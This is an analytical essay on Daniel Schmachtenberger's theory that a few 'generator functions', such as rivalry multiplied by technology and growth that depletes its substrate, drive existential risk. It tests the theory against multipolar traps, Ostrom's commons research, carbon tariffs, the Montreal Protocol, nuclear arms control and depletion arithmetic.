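# Generator functions of existential risk in Daniel Schmachtenberger's analysis of the metacrisis

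## The claim that all major risks share a few causes

Daniel Schmachtenberger, an independent thinker who speaks and writes about risks to civilization, argues that war, ecological breakdown and dangerous technologies share a few causes, which he calls generator functions. He says that a society that deals with each danger separately will keep facing new ones. He has made most of this argument in recorded conversations. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, from 2019, the host introduces him as a co-founder of the Neurohacker Collective, a supplement company. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Daniel Schmachtenberger* describes him as a founding member of the Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and society. The closest thing to a written thesis is *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a post of a few hundred words on his website, Civilization Emerging.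 Cooper (2019), in *Rise of the Emergentsia*, dates the post to June 2018.

Schmachtenberger calls the whole situation the metacrisis. The term implies that the world's separate crises share underlying causes and must be understood through them. A related term, polycrisis, usually refers to the crises themselves and the ways they worsen one another. *WHAT IS THE META-CRISIS?*, a popular account from 2026 by NonZeroSumJames, makes this distinction and calls Schmachtenberger the idea's key proponent, though other people use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction matters in practice because someone who sees a polycrisis can still address the dangers one by one, taking account of how they interact, while someone who sees a metacrisis expects the shared causes to keep producing new dangers.

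### The terms of the argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this definition in a 2002 essay. A catastrophic risk is a risk of global harm from which humanity might still recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar needlessly high, since his definition excludes planetary-scale horrors as long as some people survive them.

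Schmachtenberger applies his claim to both civilizational collapse and human extinction, and seldom separates them. His historical examples, such as the Maya, Mesopotamia and Rome, are civilizations that fell while people survived, so they don't show on their own that the same causes could lead to extinction. To make that connection, he argues in a series on the podcast Future Thinkers that civilization is now a single global system, so a collapse would leave no region unaffected, and that modern weapons and industry can damage the biosphere that any survivors would need.

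An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose action causes it. Schmachtenberger used oil as an example on The Great Simplification (2022), Nate Hagens's podcast on energy and the economy. He said that a barrel sells for what it costs to extract plus a thin margin set by competition, and that this price leaves out both what it would cost to make the oil afresh and the damage from refining and burning it.

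Schmachtenberger uses "rivalrous" more broadly than "win-lose", the gloss given in the 2018 post. He told Rutt that in a rivalrous game, some group tries to get ahead in a way that may come at the expense of outsiders or of what everyone shares. He counts arms races as rivalrous even though they can leave every side worse off, unlike a zero-sum game, the strict win-lose case of game theory, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. The opposite is an anti-rivalrous arrangement, in which one party's gain also benefits the others. Between the two he places the non-rivalrous, and his example is a supermarket with enough shopping carts for its busiest hour, where one customer's use of a cart neither helps nor hurts anyone else.

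A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage in each period. At a rate r per year, it multiplies by (1 + r)ᵗ over t years and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. For small rates, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so a quantity growing at 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. Cooper's example of exponential technology is Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every two years. That is growth of about 41 percent a year, or a factor of 1,024 over two decades.

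### What a generator function is

A generator function, in Schmachtenberger's sense, is an underlying cause that keeps producing new risks of many kinds. He told Rutt that one can find them by taking several harms, asking why each happens, and separating the causes specific to one case from those common to all. Wild birds lose their habitat to farms because the farms make money and the birds make very little. If an arms industry makes more from war than from peace, it has a reason to prefer war. The two cases have little in common except that people can profit from doing harm. He expects somebody to act on such an incentive wherever it exists, much as some organism will fill an open niche. The people who get rich this way then put pressure on laws against the harm.

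This is why Schmachtenberger sees little value in fixing risks one at a time. In the Future Thinkers series, he estimates that solving ocean dead zones or plastic pollution in isolation would delay collapse by a year at most, because so many other problems could also cause it.

The phrase "generator function" loosely resembles a term from mathematics. A *generating function* packs an infinite sequence of numbers a₀, a₁, a₂, … into a single expression, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … . For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, … has the generating function 1/(1 − 2x), and expanding that fraction gives exactly those numbers, in order, as coefficients. Schmachtenberger's generator functions are similar in that a few causes lie behind many risks. But they are identified by comparing cases, and a specific risk such as a pandemic cannot be derived from "rivalry" the way the sequence can be derived from the fraction.

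Schmachtenberger has to show that no major risk falls outside his list of causes, because nothing in the definition of such a list guarantees that it is complete. In mathematics, a generating function is complete by definition, since a fraction that failed to yield the whole sequence would not be that sequence's generating function.

### How the list of causes has changed

The 2018 post lists two causes. Schmachtenberger states the first as "Rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate." A self-terminating system is one whose normal working destroys the conditions for its own survival. On Future Thinkers, he argues at more length that rivalry has always harmed the losers directly and the commons indirectly, and that technology enlarges the harm. No rival keeps a technical lead for long after using it, because the others copy and improve the invention, so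 every side's power keeps growing. The world that has to absorb the damage is finite. Since nobody can get the world to give up the technology, the remaining choice is between an anti-rivalrous order and the end of civilization. Drones and engineered germs are, on this account, the same sort of thing as catapults and cannon, but far more powerful.

The word "multiplied" matters, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose harm is proportional to power, power doubles every T years, and the world can absorb a fixed amount of harm, L. If harm is now H, it reaches the limit after T × log₂(L/H) years. Halving the harm people do with each unit of power delays that date by only one doubling time. Even a thousandfold reduction delays it by only about ten doublings, or twenty years at the pace of Moore's law. This is the strongest argument for Schmachtenberger's view that better behaviour within a rivalrous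 system cannot be enough, but it assumes that harm keeps pace with power and that technology does not raise the limit, and either assumption could be false.

The second cause is "complicated systems subsuming their complex substrate". Schmachtenberger uses "complicated" for systems people design, such as power grids, which cannot repair themselves, and "complex" for living systems, which can. The substrate is the natural systems and resources an economy depends on. He argues that as the built world grows at the expense of the living one, both become more fragile until something fails.

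Schmachtenberger treats technology as part of both causes rather than as a separate one. It multiplies rivalry and makes up much of the complicated world, and he remarks that without it people "wouldn't have the power to induce existential risk". In his account, both causes also have a deeper source. Science has given people a good theory of causation, and with it great power, but they have no comparable theory of choice. Game theory fills that gap, so people use the power to win.

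*Critical Factors*, an undated and probably older page on the same site, Civilization Emerging, makes a looser version of the claim. It attributes the same generator functions to "[Almost] all" catastrophic risks, and its list of examples ends in "etc." It also includes volcanoes and near-Earth objects among its categories of risk. The 2018 post drops the "almost" and limits the claim to "human induced" risks, which excludes asteroids and eruptions. The distinction between natural and human-induced risks is not always clear, however. *Critical Factors* rates a severe solar storm as almost certainly existential because of the technology it would knock out.

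Prljic (2019) was already recommending the Future Thinkers series on 1 February 2019, in *Solving a generation functions of existential risk*. The series keeps the two causes, then restates them first as social incoherence (groups get worse at making sense of things and deciding together as they grow) and again as the mismatch between choice and causation. Schmachtenberger describes these as different ways of looking at the same thing.

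In his conversation with Rutt, Schmachtenberger adds a third cause, which is that breaking things is easier than building them, and people tend to solve narrowly defined problems in ways that create larger ones. The plough, for example, relieved local famine but in time helped turn land into desert. The show published the transcript as rough and unrevised, so its exact wording may be unreliable, but the count of three is clear. The third cause fills a gap, because neither cause from 2018 obviously covers an inventor who releases something ruinous without having a rival or any ill will.

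The third cause is also hard to reconcile with Schmachtenberger's claim in 2018 that all human-induced risks were symptoms of two causes. If it is a new cause, the 2018 list was incomplete. If it only restates part of the first two, the number of causes depends on presentation, and it should be possible to show how one list translates into the other. His talk of lenses suggests he would choose the second option, but he does not give the translation.

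| Source | Causes | Place of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization Emerging, undated page | Perverse incentives, broken feedback loops, win-lose dynamics, short-term decisions, "etc." | Multiplies win-lose dynamics |
| Civilization Emerging, post of 2018 | Rivalrous games; complicated systems that subsume their complex substrate | Multiplies rivalry and gives both causes their power |
| The Jim Rutt Show, 2019 | The two of 2018, and a third: breaking is easier than building, and narrow solutions create larger problems | Multiplies rivalry; often is the narrow solution |
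| The Great Simplification, 2022 | Perverse incentive, and the races that follow from it | Gives the winner of each race its advantage |
| The Great Simplification, 2023 | Skill at reaching goals without wisdom in choosing them | The means of reaching narrow goals |

Summaries of Schmachtenberger often give a different set of three causes, namely rivalry, a finite substrate and exponential technology. This set appears neither in the 2018 post nor among the three causes of 2019. It is a fair guide to the elements of the argument, but it treats technology as a cause rather than a multiplier, which changes the claim. A world without rivalry could keep technology in relative safety if technology only multiplies rivalry, but part of the danger would remain if technology is itself a cause. In the shortest version, given in *How Not to Go Extinct*, Schmachtenberger names only rivalry multiplied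 by exponential technology.

The numbered list is less prominent in Schmachtenberger's conversations with Hagens. In Hagens's own account, humanity as a whole behaves like a mindless "superorganism" that feeds on energy and grows without anyone steering it. Schmachtenberger said in 2022 that this and his "generator functions of catastrophic risk" were the same thing viewed from different perspectives. He emphasized perverse incentives most. A firm's profit can come from what it produces, but also from what it extracts and the costs it pushes onto others, and a firm or country that declines to profit in these last two ways loses ground to those that do. This is a multipolar trap, in which each competitor must do something that harms everyone or lose to those who do it.

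By the next year he had proposed a more basic cause. In a conversation about artificial intelligence on The Great Simplification, which organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023) dates to 17 May, he traced human-induced problems to an ability to achieve goals that has become separated from the ability to choose good ones. For example, an agency that fights world hunger has reason to favour fertilizers and pesticides that ruin soil and kill pollinators if its budget depends on how many people it feeds. This can happen without greed or rivalry. Competition enters later, because groups that restrain themselves for the sake of wider goals tend to lose to groups that do not. He also called for systems without built-in obligations to grow exponentially, which the 2018 post covers in half a sentence.

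This is less of a break than it looks in the table. Narrow goals pursued with great skill are very close to the mismatch of choice and causation that he had already put under the two causes in 2018. Hagens, at least, was still using the term when he told listeners to understand "the generator functions" in his introduction to a conversation on progress in The Great Simplification (2024). Popular retellings have not always kept the restriction to human-induced risks. NonZeroSumJames includes meteor strikes and supervolcanoes among the interrelated threats, though no theory of human rivalry could account for them.

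### Four claims and a missing proof

Schmachtenberger usually states the thesis in one breath. It contains at least four claims, which need different evidence.

1. The major risks share causes.
2. The list of those causes is complete for the risks that humans bring about.
3. If nobody deals with the causes, they will end civilization.
4. Removing them is both necessary and sufficient for a civilization that does not destroy itself.

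The 2018 post contains the first three claims and the "necessary" half of the last. The word "sufficient" comes from the conversation with Rutt. The claim that risks share causes is the easiest to accept, but it implies very little. Several risks might share a cause that is unrelated to the others, and a shared cause might do damage for centuries without leading to an existential catastrophe.

The claim depends on what "cause" means, since a cause can make a risk more likely without being necessary for it. Competition between laboratories, for example, may make the leak of a dangerous germ more likely because hurried people cut corners, but a careful laboratory with no competitors could still have a leak. Removing competition would therefore lower the risk without eliminating it. Removing the shared causes would prevent all human-induced risks only if each of those risks required at least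 one of the causes. Even then, natural risks such as an asteroid impact would remain.

The claim that rivalry must be removed depends on the prediction that it will otherwise cause collapse. If people could control rivalry indefinitely, they would not have to remove it. Rutt suggested to Schmachtenberger that a reformed democracy could do this by getting money out of politics and making polluters pay the full cost of their externalities. Schmachtenberger answered that this is impossible in principle, because the officials who would enforce such rules have rivalrous incentives of their own, and countries that adopt the rules lose ground to countries that refuse. This is a strong argument that regulation is difficult, but to show that lasting control is impossible, he would have to rule out every arrangement that partly works and lasts.

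Schmachtenberger's most confident and least supported claim is that three causes account for every major risk. He told Rutt that one could set out the causes and prove that they cover every risk, including environmental decline, world war, runaway technology and the failure of grids and economies, but that the proof would take longer than their conversation allowed. In June 2026, *Existential Risk*, the page that gathers the writing on the subject from his website, Civilization Emerging, had two texts on it, and neither contained a proof. This is weak evidence that none exists, since one may be in another paper or draft. Until a proof appears, the claim rests on his word and on any cases people test it against.

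One can guess how a proof might run. People cause harm either on purpose or as a side effect. Deliberate harm on a global scale takes somebody willing to gain at everyone else's expense, which is rivalry. Side effects come from an economy that wears down its substrate or, under the third cause, from solutions that were too narrow. Together, the three causes would cover nearly all deliberate and accidental harm. But "the solution was too narrow" fits almost any mistake, and tracing a risk to it may only mean that somebody failed to foresee something. The proof would therefore make the list complete by making it nearly empty of content. The 2018 version, which names only two causes, is easier to refute and therefore more interesting.

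## How competition harms everyone who takes part

Rivalry comes first in both of Schmachtenberger's numbered lists of causes. He defines it broadly enough that a group can be playing a rivalrous game even if it harms no one, as long as it keeps open the option of gaining at others' expense. He told The Jim Rutt Show that the group may be a single person, a company or a country, and that it may win by fighting a war, using up an environment or cornering a market. He sees both nation states and private balance sheets as foundations of rivalry, so his definition covers most of modern life.

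Schmachtenberger extends his criticism of competition to voting. On Future Thinkers, he imagined a proposal for a bridge that would shorten the drive to work but kill the local owls and damage a fishery. Because people can only vote for or against it, those who want the bridge and those who want the owls become opposing camps, and nobody looks for a plan that would suit both. The bridge might work a little further along the river, or, if one company accounts for most of the traffic, that company might be able to move. He also estimated that nearly all of the world's economic activity, which he put at about 70 trillion dollars, does some harm along its supply chains.

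By this definition, two bakeries on the same street are also playing a rivalrous game, since each would gladly take the other's customers. Their competition may well give the street better and cheaper bread, and if one of them closes, the loss is real but small. Finding rivalry behind a disaster proves little, because most successes involve rivalry too. Schmachtenberger needs a further argument, the multipolar trap, to show that some rivalrous games leave all the players worse off and that no player can stop alone.

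### The multipolar trap

Suppose a factory starts dumping waste in a river to save the cost of treating it. Its own waste makes the water only slightly worse. Customers still buy its goods and workers still take its jobs, so its profit margins rise. The other factories on the river must then dump their waste too or compete at a disadvantage. Once they all do, the fish die and every factory is worse off than at the start, including the first, which has lost its advantage. None of them can afford to go back to treating waste while the others dump it.

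Schmachtenberger told Rutt that each round of damage used to end in a new line of business, such as water purifiers, which then led to the next round. With more people and more power per person, he fears that the damage from one of these rounds could be permanent. He gives the same account of people racing to cut down a forest and of countries building AI weapons because a rival has.

The idea is older than the name. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, described herders on a pasture open to all, each of whom gains by adding animals until the grass is gone. He also described a factory owner beside a stream who struggles to see why he has no natural right to muddy the water. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, had already stated the problem in general terms. He argued that in a large group without coercion or some separate reward for helping, "rational, self-interested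 individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests", even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it.

In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander collected fourteen cases under the name "multipolar trap", among them arms races, overwork and bad scientific practice. He emphasized that competition selects for those who sacrifice something they value to get ahead. They prosper, and the rest must make the same sacrifice or drop out. In the end the competitors rank about as they did before, but none of them still has what they sacrificed.

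A small calculation shows why good intentions and clear understanding may not be enough. Ten firms share a lake. Each firm that pollutes gains 4 but lowers every firm's payoff by 1, including its own. If k other firms pollute, a firm that stays clean ends with −k, while one that pollutes ends with 4 − (k + 1), or 3 − k.

| Other firms that pollute | Result for a firm that stays clean | Result for a firm that pollutes |
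|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −6 |

Polluting leaves the firm 3 better off, whatever the others do. If all ten pollute, each ends at −6, although each could have had 0 if none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes Olson's argument as having that structure.

The result depends on the numbers. If a cleaner process cut the private gain from polluting from 4 to less than 1, even a selfish firm would lose by polluting, since its own share of the damage is 1. A fine of more than 3 would also stop it, but somebody has to be able to collect it.

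The firms' motives matter too. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blogger's reply, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume complete selfishness, and that people who were only 95 percent selfish would do much better. This could mean that each firm counts another firm's loss as one-twentieth of its own. On the lake, the harm to the nine others would then count for only 0.45 against a gain of 3, so a firm would still pollute. It would have to give their losses a third of the weight of its own before it stopped. With 62 firms, each still losing 1 to every polluter, one-twentieth would be enough to stop a firm polluting, because 61 × 0.05 is 3.05. A little altruism can therefore be enough in a large group if the harm to each person does not shrink as the group grows. It often does shrink, as when a factory's carbon emissions spread a small amount of damage over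 the whole planet.

Not every rivalrous game has these payoffs. In a war that one side wins outright, the winner may come out ahead. The bakeries compete by pleasing customers, so they may leave the street as a whole better off. Alexander lists this among the reasons why competition has not already ruined everything. The trap shows how rivalry can harm everyone who takes part, but not that rivalry in Schmachtenberger's broad sense usually does.

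### Why he thinks regulation must fail

Schmachtenberger agrees with most economists that an unregulated market cannot get out of these traps, because people in a market respond to prices and to one another, and nobody directs the whole. He also accepts that this is a standard argument for having a state. If people will otherwise cut down every tree because their neighbours would, someone needs enough force to hold them all to an agreement. Hardin proposed the same remedy, calling it "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". Schmachtenberger suspects that rulers built states mainly to concentrate power, though his case against regulation does not depend on this.

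Schmachtenberger disagrees with liberals about whether the remedy can last. He called Rutt's reformed democracy formally impossible, partly because of domestic politics. Judges, politicians, lawyers and lobbyists all pursue their careers and incomes inside the economy they are supposed to control. The field of economics that studies officials in this way is called public choice theory.

Schmachtenberger concludes that money influences power more deeply than law does, so the people a law restrains will eventually weaken it. Suppose a government proposes a law that would cost an industry a great deal, and the industry responds by funding a rival candidate. Reformers could try to limit campaign money, but they would need the votes of politicians who depend on it, and donors can hide their gifts behind offshore accounts and think tanks. A multinational company can also threaten to move its headquarters,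 and its taxes, to a country without the law.

Rutt pointed out that Olson had anticipated much of this. A few firms that each stand to lose millions will organize more readily than millions of citizens who each stand to gain a few dollars. But Olson expected even the members of small groups to do less for their common purpose than would be best for them, and the largest members to contribute a disproportionate share.

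The sociologist Pamela Oliver disputes that size is such a handicap. In *paradox of group size*, she argues that the theory conflicts with empirical research and that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. A campaign for cleaner air can succeed if enough citizens take part, even if some don't.

Rutt also objected that every organization has this problem, yet companies still manage, roughly, to make self-interested employees serve the shareholders. Schmachtenberger replied that companies suffer from the same faults as governments. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, since a company can have badly behaved staff and still do its work. Some private interests also support regulation. A prosecutor can build a career on convicting polluters, and a firm that has already paid for clean equipment has good reason to want a law that makes its rivals pay too.

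The other part of his reasoning concerns relations between countries. A national law binds only one country, and if that country grows more slowly than its rivals, its citizens will press for repeal. Since there is no world government, nobody can enforce rules on countries as a state does within its borders. The United Nations cannot make a member with nuclear weapons give them up, because nobody could safely use force against it if it refused.

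Secrecy makes cooperation even harder. Competitors gain by hiding what they know and misleading each other, so the parties to an agreement have trouble telling who is keeping it. Schmachtenberger sees this at every level, from intelligence agencies of one country competing for the same budget to colleagues in one office competing for the same promotion.

Schmachtenberger described to Rutt two imaginary countries with equal populations and equal wealth. One forbids anyone to own more than ten times what the poorest person owns, and the other sets no limit. He expects the unequal country to win a war between them, because one man who owns nearly everything can coordinate his wealth more easily than a million people can coordinate theirs. The example leaves out whether the unequal country's people would fight as hard for that man's property as the other country's citizens would for their own,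 so it does not establish that fairer countries must lose.

### Rutt's carbon tax and tariff

Rutt proposed about a dozen powerful settings for the whole economy instead of thousands of detailed regulations. His two examples were a 200 percent tax on advertising, to stop companies from inventing demand, and a carbon tax that would start at 50 dollars a ton and rise by 10 dollars a year for 15 years, to 200 dollars.

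He answered the objection that other countries would refuse the carbon tax by proposing a tariff. If China did not tax carbon, the United States could charge a tariff on Chinese goods equal to the American tax that would have applied to them. Rutt called this a partial fix. Schmachtenberger replied that Brazil or Russia could keep buying the untaxed goods, China would keep growing, and Americans who saw themselves falling behind would turn against the law.

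If five of the ten firms on the lake sign a binding agreement to stay clean while the other five carry on polluting, each member ends at −5. That is better than the −6 it would have had with no agreement, so a deal can be worth making even if half the firms refuse to join. (Four members would gain nothing, since six polluters would still leave each of them at −6.) But the outsiders end at −1, a gap of the kind Schmachtenberger expects to cause resentment, and any member that broke the agreement alone would gain 3.

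If the members charge each outsider more than 3 for the right to sell in their market, the outsiders do better to stop polluting, and all ten firms end at 0. The charge works only if access to that market is worth more than 3 to the outsiders. If they can sell nearly everything elsewhere, they will leave and go on polluting. The dispute between Rutt and Schmachtenberger therefore depends partly on quantities that logic alone cannot settle, such as the size of the taxing countries' market and the cost of losing access to it.

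The European Union has since introduced a version of Rutt's tariff. Its carbon border levy covers imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. Importers had to report the emissions from producing these goods from October 2023, and imports have incurred a charge since January 2026. The charge is based on the price in the EU's carbon market, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. Under rules adopted in 2025, importers cannot buy the certificates used to pay the charge until February 2027, so it is too early to measure how the payments affect emissions.

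Other governments' actions are more informative so far. Brazil passed a law to create a carbon market in December 2024, and in 2025 China extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium. Schmachtenberger used these two countries as his example of trade that would escape the tariff. Both had other reasons to act, and a carbon market that gives away most of its permits puts little pressure on anyone, so the levy deserves only some of the credit. Still, a government whose exporters face the levy can keep the money at home by pricing carbon itself, which gives it a selfish reason to cooperate.

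His objection is still partly right, because a steelmaker with one clean plant and several dirty ones can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The levy then changes where the steel goes, but total emissions stay about the same.

### Communities that manage a commons

Rutt also mentioned Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how people govern shared resources. Schmachtenberger's reply dealt with governments that regulate markets, but Ostrom's cases mostly concern users who make and enforce rules among themselves.

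Ostrom and her colleagues searched more than 500 case studies for ones with comparable records. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers, 33 had worked out their own rules about who could fish where and how. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a larger share than among government-run systems. All these groups faced Hardin's problem, and many had found ways to manage it.

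She could not find particular rules that worked everywhere. Instead she identified eight conditions that long-lived arrangements tended to meet and failed ones did not:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its limits lie.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also bear more of the cost.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. The users themselves, or monitors who answer to them, watch both the resource and its users.
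5. Penalties start low and rise for people who keep breaking the rules.
6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. The government respects the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of something larger, several layers of organization share the work.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies relevant to these conditions and found good empirical support for them, though it reworded some of the conditions.

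Laboratory experiments help explain why the conditions matter. Ostrom's group gave eight people tokens to divide between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource that paid less as they overused it. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource. Game theory predicted they would put in 64, and people who could not talk to one another put in even more. When the experimenters let them talk, they cut back and earned more, although nothing forced them to keep their promises.

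The field cases also differ from the usual theoretical solution. If the ten firms meet every year, each can threaten to pollute forever once any other firm does. A firm that cheats then gains 3 once and loses 6 in every later year, so cheating is worthwhile only if the firm values each year at less than a third of the year before. In principle this threat could keep the lake clean without any government, but Ostrom's group found no community that relied on it. People used monitoring and small penalties instead, which let a group survive occasional cheating.

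Schmachtenberger can accept nearly all of this. He told Rutt that lying and cheating bring little advantage in a tribe, where everybody knows everybody and sees what they do, because others soon find out. He puts the limit for such a group at Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 people one person can maintain stable relationships with. On this view, Ostrom's fishers succeed because they are few and visible to one another, and we can infer little from their success about eight billion strangers who share an atmosphere. Her results partly support him, because theory predicted behaviour well where people did not know one another and could not communicate.

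But Ostrom's cases weaken the claim that protecting shared resources is impossible while people pursue private gain. The fishers and farmers she studied sold their catch and crops in ordinary markets, under ordinary governments, and still protected what they shared. Ostrom concluded that people's ability to change the rules they live under varies from one situation to the next, and that it is not logically necessary for them to remain trapped. It is uncertain whether her eight conditions can hold for the whole planet. Nobody can exclude outsiders from the atmosphere, but governments can monitor emissions and divide the work among several levels.

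### Agreements between states

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that all the world's governments can escape a trap together. In 1987 a group of countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and they have ended about 99 percent of the production and use of the substances it controls, without a world government forcing anyone to comply. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, much as Rutt would have done with carbon, and richer members paid into a fund to help poorer ones change over.

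Schmachtenberger's defenders can fairly say that this was an easy case. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost. In the lake example, this would be like the gain from polluting falling from 4 to about 1. Far more people depend on fossil fuels, and for far more things. The treaty also had a side effect that fits his account of narrow solutions. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce as well.

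Cheating also occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Monitoring and pressure from other countries then brought the emissions back down, without anything like a monopoly of force.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because Schmachtenberger uses nuclear-armed states as his example of powers that nobody can compel. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, made most of the cuts, partly under treaties that let each side inspect the other. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal. Schmachtenberger is right that nobody could have forced Washington or Moscow to disarm, but his argument overlooks reciprocity, since the two rivals found it in their interest to reduce their arsenals together.

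The treaties caused only part of the decline. The Soviet Union also collapsed, and both sides had many old warheads they no longer wanted. The 12,000 warheads that remain are still enough for a catastrophe. The arrangement has also proved reversible. New START, the last treaty to limit the long-range arsenals of the United States and Russia, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor in force. Meanwhile, China, which the treaty never covered, had been adding to its arsenal.

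This history supports Schmachtenberger's best reply to the examples of cooperation. An agreement that lapses after forty years has postponed the danger. Governments must keep renewing such agreements for as long as the weapons exist, and a single failure could be final. A treaty that takes decades to work may also come too late for a technology that spreads in a few years.

These are good reasons to doubt that regulation will be enough, but he made a stronger claim to Rutt, that reform is formally impossible. That would mean no amount of skill or luck could make it succeed, and the details of particular treaties would not matter. If reform instead tends to be too partial, too slow or too easy to undo, its success depends on how fast new traps appear and how fast people learn to close them, and the record so far is mixed.

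The stronger claim would also count against Schmachtenberger's own remedy, because the people who build an anti-rivalrous society would have to begin inside the present one, with the same competitors and temptations. He concedes this difficulty. He told Rutt that even billionaires who agree with him feel trapped, because they see no other system to join while everyone else stays in this one. His answer is that a small group could start a society whose members trust one another with true information, solve problems better as a result, and attract others by living well. That could happen only if cooperation can sustain itself in a world still full of rivals, and if it can, Rutt's reforms might work too.

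## Growth that uses up what it depends on

Schmachtenberger's second cause is that complicated systems, which people design, grow at the expense of the complex, living systems that supply them. This can be ruinous even without competition. A society that had settled every quarrel with its neighbours could still exhaust its soil through farming.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger explained the difference between things that repair themselves and things that don't. A forest grows back after a fire and a cut heals, but a broken laptop or a burnt house doesn't repair itself. When people cut down a tree to build a house, they turn something that repairs itself into something that somebody has to maintain. A single house does little harm, but as people keep building, the share of the world that cannot repair itself rises, and so does the energy they put through it.

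Schmachtenberger argued that other predators can't overhunt one region and move to another, because they are adapted to one kind of place. Polar bears that killed too many seals would starve, because they could not live on the savannah. People who overhunted one region could make new clothes and weapons and move to the next, but an economy that already covers the planet has no other region to move to.

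Rutt remarked that people and their livestock make up most of the weight of large mammals, and that domesticated birds account for about 70 percent of the weight of all birds. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) reached similar figures in *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* by combining estimates from hundreds of studies. They estimated that wild mammals make up only about 4 percent of all mammals by weight.

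Schmachtenberger blames open loops, material flows that deplete a source at one end and pile up waste at the other. Mining phosphorus for fertilizer, for example, depletes the rock deposits it comes from. Much of the phosphorus that farmers spread on fields then ends up in rivers and coastal seas, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen. A farm that returns manure and crop waste to its own fields closes most of the loop. Civilization Emerging calls for such closed loops throughout the economy.

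### Whether the built world is more fragile

Schmachtenberger calls living systems "anti-fragile", a term from the writer Nassim Taleb for things that gain from stress, as muscles do from exercise. Recovering from stress, as a forest does when it grows back after a fire, is a weaker property. Living systems can also fail permanently, as when a rainforest burns too often and turns into grassland.

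The built world also seems better able to repair itself if we count the people in it. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity within seconds, much as Schmachtenberger would expect of a tightly connected grid. The grid could not repair itself, but engineers had restored nearly all of the power by the next morning. They relied partly on electricity from France and Morocco, so connections of the kind that can spread a failure also helped the grid recover.

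Ordinary disasters have become less deadly as the built world has grown. In the EM-DAT disaster database, droughts, floods, storms and earthquakes killed several hundred thousand people a year on average in the 1920s. The average for the 2010s was well under 100,000, although the world's population had more than tripled. Dams, storm warnings and grain shipped from elsewhere help explain the decline. Schmachtenberger could still be right that the whole system is becoming more fragile, because a system can get better at absorbing common shocks and worse at absorbing rare ones. A region that imports its food survives a local drought easily, but would be in trouble if ports closed everywhere. His claim is plausible but largely untested, because nobody has a good record of global failures from which to measure that danger.

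### The arithmetic of a finite stock

The case against open loops is easier to state exactly when the stock is finite and use of it grows. Let S be the stock, C the present yearly use and r the growth rate. Use after t years is Ce^(rt), so total use over T years is C(e^(rT) − 1)/r. Setting that equal to S and solving for T gives the number of years left:

T = ln(1 + rS/C) / r

Take a stock that would last 1,000 years at the present rate of use.

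| Yearly change in use | Years left | Years left if the stock is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| +3% | 114 | 137 |
| +1% | 240 | 304 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| −0.05% | 1,386 | never runs out |
| −0.1% | never runs out | never runs out |

At 3 percent growth, discovering a second stock as large as the first adds only about 23 years, the time it takes use to double. Recycling 90 percent of what people use would cut the net draw on the stock to a tenth, but at 3 percent growth the stock would still last only about 190 years. This is why Schmachtenberger asks for closed loops and an end to obligatory growth together. Even a decline in use of a tenth of a percent a year would make the stock last forever.

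The formula requires a value for S, which people usually don't know. The United States Geological Survey puts the world's reserves of phosphate rock at about 74 billion tonnes, enough for roughly 310 years at the present rate of mining. If use grew by 2 percent a year, they would last about 98 years. But reserves include only the rock worth mining at today's prices. The Survey puts all known phosphate resources at more than 300 billion tonnes, which would last about 163 years at the same growth rate. Use may not grow that fast for long, since the United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s.

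Economists object more broadly that as a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so people look for more of it, waste less and switch to substitutes. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected shortages, bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. All five fell, so Simon won. He was somewhat lucky, as Ehrlich would have won over most ten-year periods of the twentieth century, but the metals didn't run out in those periods either.

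Lithium, which is used in batteries, is a newer case. Hagens pointed out on The Great Simplification in October 2022 that it cost 900 percent more than a few years before, and took this as a sign that material limits were near. The price peaked within weeks. Mining companies had already responded to the rising price by opening new mines, and by 2024 it had fallen more than 80 percent from its peak.

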